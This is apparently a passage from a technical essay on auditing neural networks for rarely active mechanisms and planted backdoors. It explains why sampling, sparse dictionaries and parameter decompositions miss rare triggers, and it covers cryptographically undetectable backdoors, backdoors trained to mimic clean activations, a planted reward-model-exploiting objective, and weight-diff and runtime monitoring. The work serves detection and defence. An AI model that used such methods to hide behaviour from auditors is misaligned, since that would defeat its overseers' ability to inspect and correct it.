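Sampling works well for estimating ordinary accuracy, and it requires no understanding of the network. If a network makes one mistake on 1,000 random sequences, an auditor can be 95% confident that its accuracy is above 99.5%, a higher figure than any of the short proofs gives. But this only holds for inputs drawn in the same way as the sample.

A proof gives certainty about the inputs it covers. The cubic proof certifies 95.3% of sequences, so a network that misbehaved on only one of the remaining 790,000 or so could still pass. To rule that out, an auditor would need a theorem about every input, which is the kind that interference makes hardest to prove. They would also need a formal definition of the behaviour they are worried about. Gross and colleagues can formally define finding the largest number, but nobody has a formal definition of deceiving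 a user.

An auditor learns little about a network from a vacuous bound, since the network may still be perfectly accurate. The bound is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the proof may have been more pessimistic than necessary, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge about their own treatment of the older explanation.

A heuristic estimate could be useful where no proof is available and sampling would take too long. ARC hopes that good estimates for the largest models would reveal when a model behaves well on every training input but pursues other goals. Until good estimates exist for trained networks, an auditor could treat a heuristic estimate as a reason to investigate further, but not as clearance. Estimates are least reliable when someone has deliberately arranged the weights, for example to plant a backdoor, because the method assumes such structure is absent until someone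 finds it. ARC therefore expects that the search for structure would have to run alongside training, and an auditor who receives only the finished model couldn't do that.

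## Mechanisms that are rarely active and audits that miss them

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. It is an extreme case of a rarely used mechanism. A large language model may also have many harmless mechanisms that it rarely uses, such as one for an obscure file format or a dialect with few speakers. In theory, networks can store such mechanisms using few resources. But most methods for finding mechanisms learn from examples and can easily miss one that the examples never activate.

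### Why rare mechanisms are cheap to keep

In Bushnaq and Mendel's packing construction, the squared noise grows in proportion to $kT$, where $T$ is the number of mechanisms and $k$ is the number active at once. Suppose every mechanism is active on the same fraction $p$ of tokens, which is its density. Then $k = pT$ on average, and the estimate $T \approx N/(kn)$ becomes

$$T \approx \sqrt{\frac{N}{np}}.$$

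For a trillion parameters and mechanisms of 10,000 parameters each, again ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

| Density of each mechanism | Mechanisms that fit | Active per token |
|---|---|---|
| One token in 10,000 | 1 million | 100 |
| One token in a million | 10 million | 10 |
| One token in 100 million | 100 million | 1 |

If all mechanisms become 100 times rarer, ten times as many fit.

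Real mechanisms presumably differ in density. Adding one with density $p$ to a network with $T$ mechanisms, $k$ of them active at a time, raises $kT$ by about $pT + k$. With a million mechanisms and 100 active, a new one that runs on every tenth token adds about 100,000. One that runs on one token in 10,000 adds 200, and one that almost never runs adds 100. The term $pT$ is the interference that the new mechanism causes while it runs. The term $k$ comes from its idle weights, which pick up stray signals from the active mechanisms however rarely it runs.

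The benefit of a mechanism also shrinks as it becomes rarer. One that lowers the loss by 10 nats on one token in a billion lowers the average loss by only $10^{-8}$ nats. Below some density, this gain is smaller than the loss added by noise from the mechanism's idle weights, so we shouldn't expect ordinary training to produce arbitrarily rare mechanisms. But an attacker can fine-tune a model with a trigger in every tenth training example, and the same trigger may then appear once in a billion tokens of ordinary use, or never.

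### How much text an audit needs

If a mechanism is active on one in a billion tokens and an auditor runs the model on 100 million tokens of ordinary text, the expected number of activations is 0.1. The chance of seeing at least one is $1 - e^{-0.1}$, or about 10%. If the auditor sees no activation in $n$ tokens, they can be 95% confident only that the mechanism is active on less than about $3/n$ of tokens, since $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05.

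| Tokens tested | Chance of activating a mechanism with density $10^{-9}$ | Upper bound on density if nothing happens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10% | $3 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 1 billion | 63% | $3 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 3 billion | 95% | $10^{-9}$ |
| 10 billion | over 99.9% | $3 \times 10^{-10}$ |

A service that processes a trillion tokens a day would activate this mechanism about 1,000 times a day. An auditor who tested 100 million tokens and saw no activations couldn't rule out a rate of 30,000 a day.

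These figures treat tokens as independent, which is optimistic. Suppose the text comes in documents of 1,000 tokens, and the mechanism is active on 100 tokens of any document that triggers it. At the same density, only one document in 100 million triggers it. The 100 million tokens make up only 100,000 documents, so the chance of seeing the mechanism even once drops from 10% to 0.1%.

The bound also applies only to text like the sample. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ ten-token triggers, and the one that works may never appear in ordinary text.

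### Why dictionaries leave out rare features

If a dictionary entry for feature $i$ lowers the training loss by $g_i$ whenever the feature is active, it lowers the average loss by $p_i g_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the feature is active. When the number of entries is limited, keeping those with the largest $p_i g_i$ gives the lowest loss.

If a feature is active on one token in a billion, and a dictionary entry for it would lower the loss by 100 on each of those tokens, the average gain is $10^{-7}$ per token. Splitting a common feature, active on 1% of tokens, into two narrower ones might lower the loss by only 0.001 on those tokens, but the average gain would be $10^{-5}$, a hundred times larger. The rare feature's effect on the model's behavior doesn't enter into this comparison, because the loss measures only how well the dictionary reconstructs the activations.

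Training procedures that revive inactive dictionary entries make rare mechanisms even harder to capture. Many entries in large dictionaries stop activating during training. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* reports that up to 90% did so in runs without countermeasures, and that only 12 million of the 34 million entries in the dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were still active. A common countermeasure finds entries that have not activated for some period, often about ten million tokens, and trains them on the remaining error. An entry with a density of $10^{-9}$, meaning it activates on one token in a billion, has a 99% chance of not activating in ten million tokens, so this procedure would usually treat it as dead even if it were correct.

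The researchers who trained the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries in 2024 studied which concepts got an entry, using groups such as chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Engels and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that whether a concept gets an entry depends predictably on how often it occurs. A dictionary had about a 50% chance of having an entry for a concept whose frequency was close to one over the number of working entries. By that rule, a dictionary with 12 million working entries has about even odds of including a concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens, and it would need about a billion working entries to have the same odds for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Several related entries may together express a concept that has no entry of its own, but an auditor reading a list of entries wouldn't see it.

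*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a similar failure with photographs of birds. Very few of the birds have purple underparts, and the dictionary learned no entry for this feature. None of the four images retrieved for it showed purple underparts. The study also gives a reason to be careful with larger dictionaries. As the number of entries rose from 128 to 4,096, even untrained dictionaries scored steadily better at matching concepts, because more entries produce more accidental matches.

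Examining rarely active entries is also a poor way to find rare mechanisms. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* reports that more than half of the entries in one dictionary were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all of these rare entries had nearly the same encoder weights, and one input activated 95% of them.

An auditor also can't assume that a larger dictionary will still have a feature that a smaller one had. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* examines 22 features that the Claude 3 Sonnet researchers listed as relevant to safety in their one-million-entry dictionary, and reports related features in the 34-million-entry dictionary for only seven. This is one person's tally and depends on what counts as related, but seven of 22 is low for features that people would want to rely on.

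### Where a parameter decomposition puts them

A dictionary can leave out a feature, but the components of a parameter decomposition must add up to the trained weights, so they must include the weights of even a rarely active mechanism. That mechanism may not get its own component, though, because the losses that separate mechanisms depend on the data.

In APD, the simplicity penalty applies only to components active on the current input. A component that is never active can have any rank without penalty, so a single one can hold the weights of every mechanism that the data doesn't use. Braun and colleagues describe such a leftover component as a way the method can fail.

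SPD has no separate component for leftover weights, so the weights of a rare mechanism end up either in the rank-one components or in the small difference between their sum and the trained weights. APD and SPD treat the biases as one component that is always active, so neither method assigns a bias to the trigger detector whose threshold it sets.

VPD's remainder can have any rank, so Bushnaq and colleagues particularly want it to contain nothing that affects the output. The ablation losses should ensure this but are imperfect, so VPD also penalises the remainder's size.

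The size penalty works without any data, and it should push the weights of rare mechanisms out of the remainder and into pieces. But it doesn't care which pieces. Suppose the training data never activates ten particular mechanisms, whose weights in one matrix add up to $AB^\top$, with one column of $A$ and one of $B$ for each mechanism. For any invertible ten-by-ten matrix $M$,

$$AB^\top = (AM)(BM^{-\top})^\top.$$

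The right-hand side is also a sum of ten rank-one pieces, but each can be a blend of all ten mechanisms. In both decompositions, every piece has importance 0 on the training data, so the losses are equal apart from small interference effects. An auditor who inspected the blended pieces might not recognise any of the mechanisms.

A rare mechanism can also end up inside a common piece if both write in the same direction. The frequency penalty does almost nothing to prevent this. If a piece needed on half of the tokens also does a job needed on one token in a billion, moving that job to its own piece lowers the penalty of 4.0 by only about $7 \times 10^{-9}$.

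The analysis could leave out a rare piece even if the decomposition separated it correctly. Bushnaq and colleagues count a piece as in use if its average importance is above $10^{-6}$. A piece that is fully needed on one token in a billion has an average importance of $10^{-9}$, so they would count it as unused, as they do roughly 29,000 of the 38,912 pieces. Its mechanism would have been active about 13 times in the 13 billion tokens on which they trained VPD.

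The reconstruction test can't rule out such mechanisms either. Dropping the remainder raised the average loss by only 0.01, but a million hidden mechanisms would raise it by the same amount if losing each one added 10 nats on one token in a billion.

When the trigger does appear, the network that predicts importances has to extrapolate to an unfamiliar input, because it was trained on ordinary text. It could give an importance of 0 to the piece that is producing the output.

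Still, a decomposition gives an auditor a complete list to work through, which a dictionary doesn't. The auditor could sort the unused pieces by size and try to find out what the large ones do. They could also search for inputs on which the unused pieces and the remainder change the output most. This search would vary the texts, whereas VPD's adversary searches for damaging ablations on given texts.

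### Auditing exercises with planted behaviours

Researchers have tested auditing methods by planting a behaviour in a model and asking others to find it. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, four teams examined a model that its trainers had taught to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Three teams found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

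*AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. An investigator agent, which is a language model with tools, interacts with the target model over several turns and then predicts its hidden behaviour. Agents did best with tools that structure their prompting and require no access to the model's internals. Models that had acquired their behaviour by training on synthetic documents were the easiest to audit, and interpretability tools were also useful on these.

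An agent that succeeds by talking to a model must have drawn out the behaviour, or a description of it, within a few conversations, so its success is weak evidence about mechanisms with a density of one in a billion. It does show the advantage of choosing inputs. Suppose a behaviour appears in one in ten million ordinary conversations but in one in 50 on the right topic. An agent that finds that topic and holds 100 conversations about it has an 87% chance of seeing the behaviour.

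### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An attacker can plant a backdoor whose trigger no feasible search will find. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that some backdoors are cryptographically undetectable, meaning that no test with a feasible running time can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than guessing.

If testers can only query the model, the theorem applies to any classifier, assuming that secure digital signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe. The trigger works like a valid signature hidden in the input. Nobody can produce one without the attacker's secret key, so testing more inputs doesn't help, however they are chosen.

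If testers can read every weight, the theorem covers only a restricted kind of training, in which the first layer computes random features, the attacker secretly controls the randomness, and training adjusts only the weights on those features. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A version for ReLU networks with one hidden layer assumes instead that a particular sparse pattern is hard to detect in random data. Neither version applies to a language model in which training has adjusted all the weights, so it remains open whether someone could hide a backdoor in such a model from an auditor who has the weights.

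### Targeted data and comparisons with an earlier model

Most mechanisms that are rare in general text are more common in some particular kind of text. One that is active on a billionth of all tokens might be active on one in 100,000 tokens about organic chemistry, and a dictionary or decomposition trained on chemistry texts could learn it. O'Neill and colleagues increased the variance their dictionaries explained by training them on medical text.

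Vigouroux and Sharkey's method makes the choice of data explicit by training on both a target set of inputs to explain and a second stream of ordinary text. On ordinary text, the catch-all component stays fully switched on. The penalty on importances covers both streams but not the catch-all component, so training moves any mechanism needed only on ordinary text into that component. Training also shapes the remaining components to disturb the processing of ordinary text as little as possible.

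Vigouroux and Sharkey applied this to targets ranging from single prompts to large subtasks. They used it to extract a smaller model that handles only CSS (the language for styling web pages) from a four-block language model. An auditor with even one example of a trigger might be able to isolate the mechanism behind it. But they would have to find that example first, because the method puts anything the target data doesn't activate into the catch-all component.

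If the suspicious behaviour came from fine-tuning, the auditor doesn't need to guess its topic. Subtracting the weights before fine-tuning from those after it leaves everything that fine-tuning changed, however rarely the model uses it. *Watch the Weights* (2025) applies singular value decomposition to this difference and monitors the model's activations along the strongest directions. On 13 backdoored models, it flagged between 44% and 100% of the completions with a trigger the first time the trigger appeared. On models that had undergone unlearning, it detected 91% of questions about the removed content. It raised few false alarms in both tests.

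*Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring*, a post by the same researchers, covers public models whose training they hadn't controlled. In OLMo they found many directions related to marketing and to prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and then found similar text in a dataset that OLMo's developers had used for fine-tuning. So the directions do reflect some of what the model learned in fine-tuning. The researchers also say they can't prove or disprove that these models have backdoors, since the simulated traffic may not have contained the triggers. They add that the method can't handle superposition. If fine-tuning packs several behaviours into overlapping directions, the singular vectors will mix them, as with the ten blended mechanisms above.

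Bushnaq and colleagues suggest applying VPD to the weight difference instead, which could separate overlapping behaviours that singular vectors mix. This would again need data that activates those behaviours.

Comparing versions also requires the earlier model, and doesn't help if the attacker tampered with the original training data. An attacker who knows about such comparisons can prepare for them. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* introduces backdoors trained so that the model's activations on triggered inputs match those of a clean model. This defeats methods that look for unusual activations, but not necessarily a comparison of weights.

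### Estimating the probability of a rare output

An auditor who can say exactly which output would be bad can estimate its probability without waiting for it to happen. One way is importance sampling. The auditor draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that makes the bad output more common than it is under the real distribution $p$, and corrects for the change:

$$P(\text{bad}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\mathbf{1}(x \text{ gives the bad output})\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$

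Suppose the bad output has a true probability of $10^{-9}$ under $p$, and under $q$ it occurs 1% of the time, always on inputs that $q$ makes ten million times more likely than $p$ does. Then 10,000 samples from $q$ give about 100 bad outputs and an estimate accurate to about 10%. Ordinary sampling would take about 100 billion samples to get as many. But if $q$ almost never produces the real trigger, the estimate will probably be far too low, and the auditor will see no sign of the error.

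The other approach extrapolates from ordinary inputs. The auditor measures how far the model is from producing the bad output on each input, fits a distribution to those distances, and uses its tail to estimate the probability of the bad output. If the distances are normally distributed and the bad output lies six standard deviations from the average, its probability is about $10^{-9}$. At five standard deviations it would be nearly 300 times higher, so a small error in the fit has a large effect. Backdoors pose a bigger problem, because the bad output may come from a separate mechanism that is inactive on ordinary inputs. In that case, the distances measured on those inputs contain no information about it.

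In 2024, Wu and Hilton of ARC compared importance sampling and extrapolation as ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs in transformers with one to four layers. Importance sampling did better, and both beat ordinary sampling. The rare outputs were individual tokens that the model seldom ranks first. Nobody had planted them, so the comparison doesn't test how the methods handle a deliberate trigger.

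### Watching the model in use

Nobody can test a model on as much text as its users give it. A test on 100 million tokens would probably miss a mechanism that is active once per billion tokens. In a service that processes a trillion tokens a day, that mechanism is active about 1,000 times a day, so a monitor that checks all traffic will encounter it quickly.

False alarms are the main difficulty in monitoring for a rarely active mechanism. If one conversation in a million activates the mechanism and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the others, there are about 10,000 false alarms for every real one. Reducing the error rate to one in 100,000 leaves about ten for every real one, which people could check by hand. The monitor also has to act before the output reaches anyone to prevent harm from the first real case.

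Braun and colleagues consider anomaly detection, or flagging inputs on which a model uses unusual mechanisms, a promising use of decomposed weights. The predicted importances may be wrong on exactly these inputs, but a monitor could avoid relying on them by running each input twice, once with the complete weights and once without the remainder and the unused pieces, and flagging large differences. This would double the compute needed to run the model and would miss a rare mechanism that had merged with a common piece.

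### Rare mechanisms built from common parts

Much of a rare mechanism may consist of parts that are used often, rather than the separate machinery assumed so far. In the worked example with 1,000 features, ten on at a time, each input feature's weights are in use on 1% of inputs, while the AND of three particular features is true on only about one input in 1.4 million. A second layer could compute this AND from the ANDs of pairs, and only the few weights that combine them would be specific to it. An auditor who understood the shared parts would understand nearly all of this rare computation.

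The same may be true of some backdoors. A model that writes insecure code when it sees a trigger probably uses the same knowledge of insecure code that it uses to explain vulnerabilities to students. Only the trigger detector and its connection to that knowledge would be rarely used. An auditor could start from the knowledge of insecure code and look at what feeds into it, without knowing the trigger. This would be a much smaller search than one through all the weights, but the connection would look like an interference weight because the model never uses it on ordinary text.

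The evidence that real backdoors share weights with other mechanisms is indirect. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* compared backdoored models with models given clean fine-tuning. Scores on three general benchmarks hardly differed, but on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the differences ranged from about $-7.5$ to $+10$ points. The backdoor training had therefore changed behaviour on inputs without the trigger, as we would expect if it altered weights that other mechanisms also use. Small random differences between training runs could produce some of this spread.

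Fine-tuning might allow a more direct test. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that each weight update is a vector in parameter space, so one can write it in terms of the components of a decomposition. This would show how much the update strengthens or weakens existing components, and how much of it lies outside them and must be new. Running this test while planting a backdoor would show how much of the backdoor is new, and so how much of it an auditor who knew only the common components would miss.
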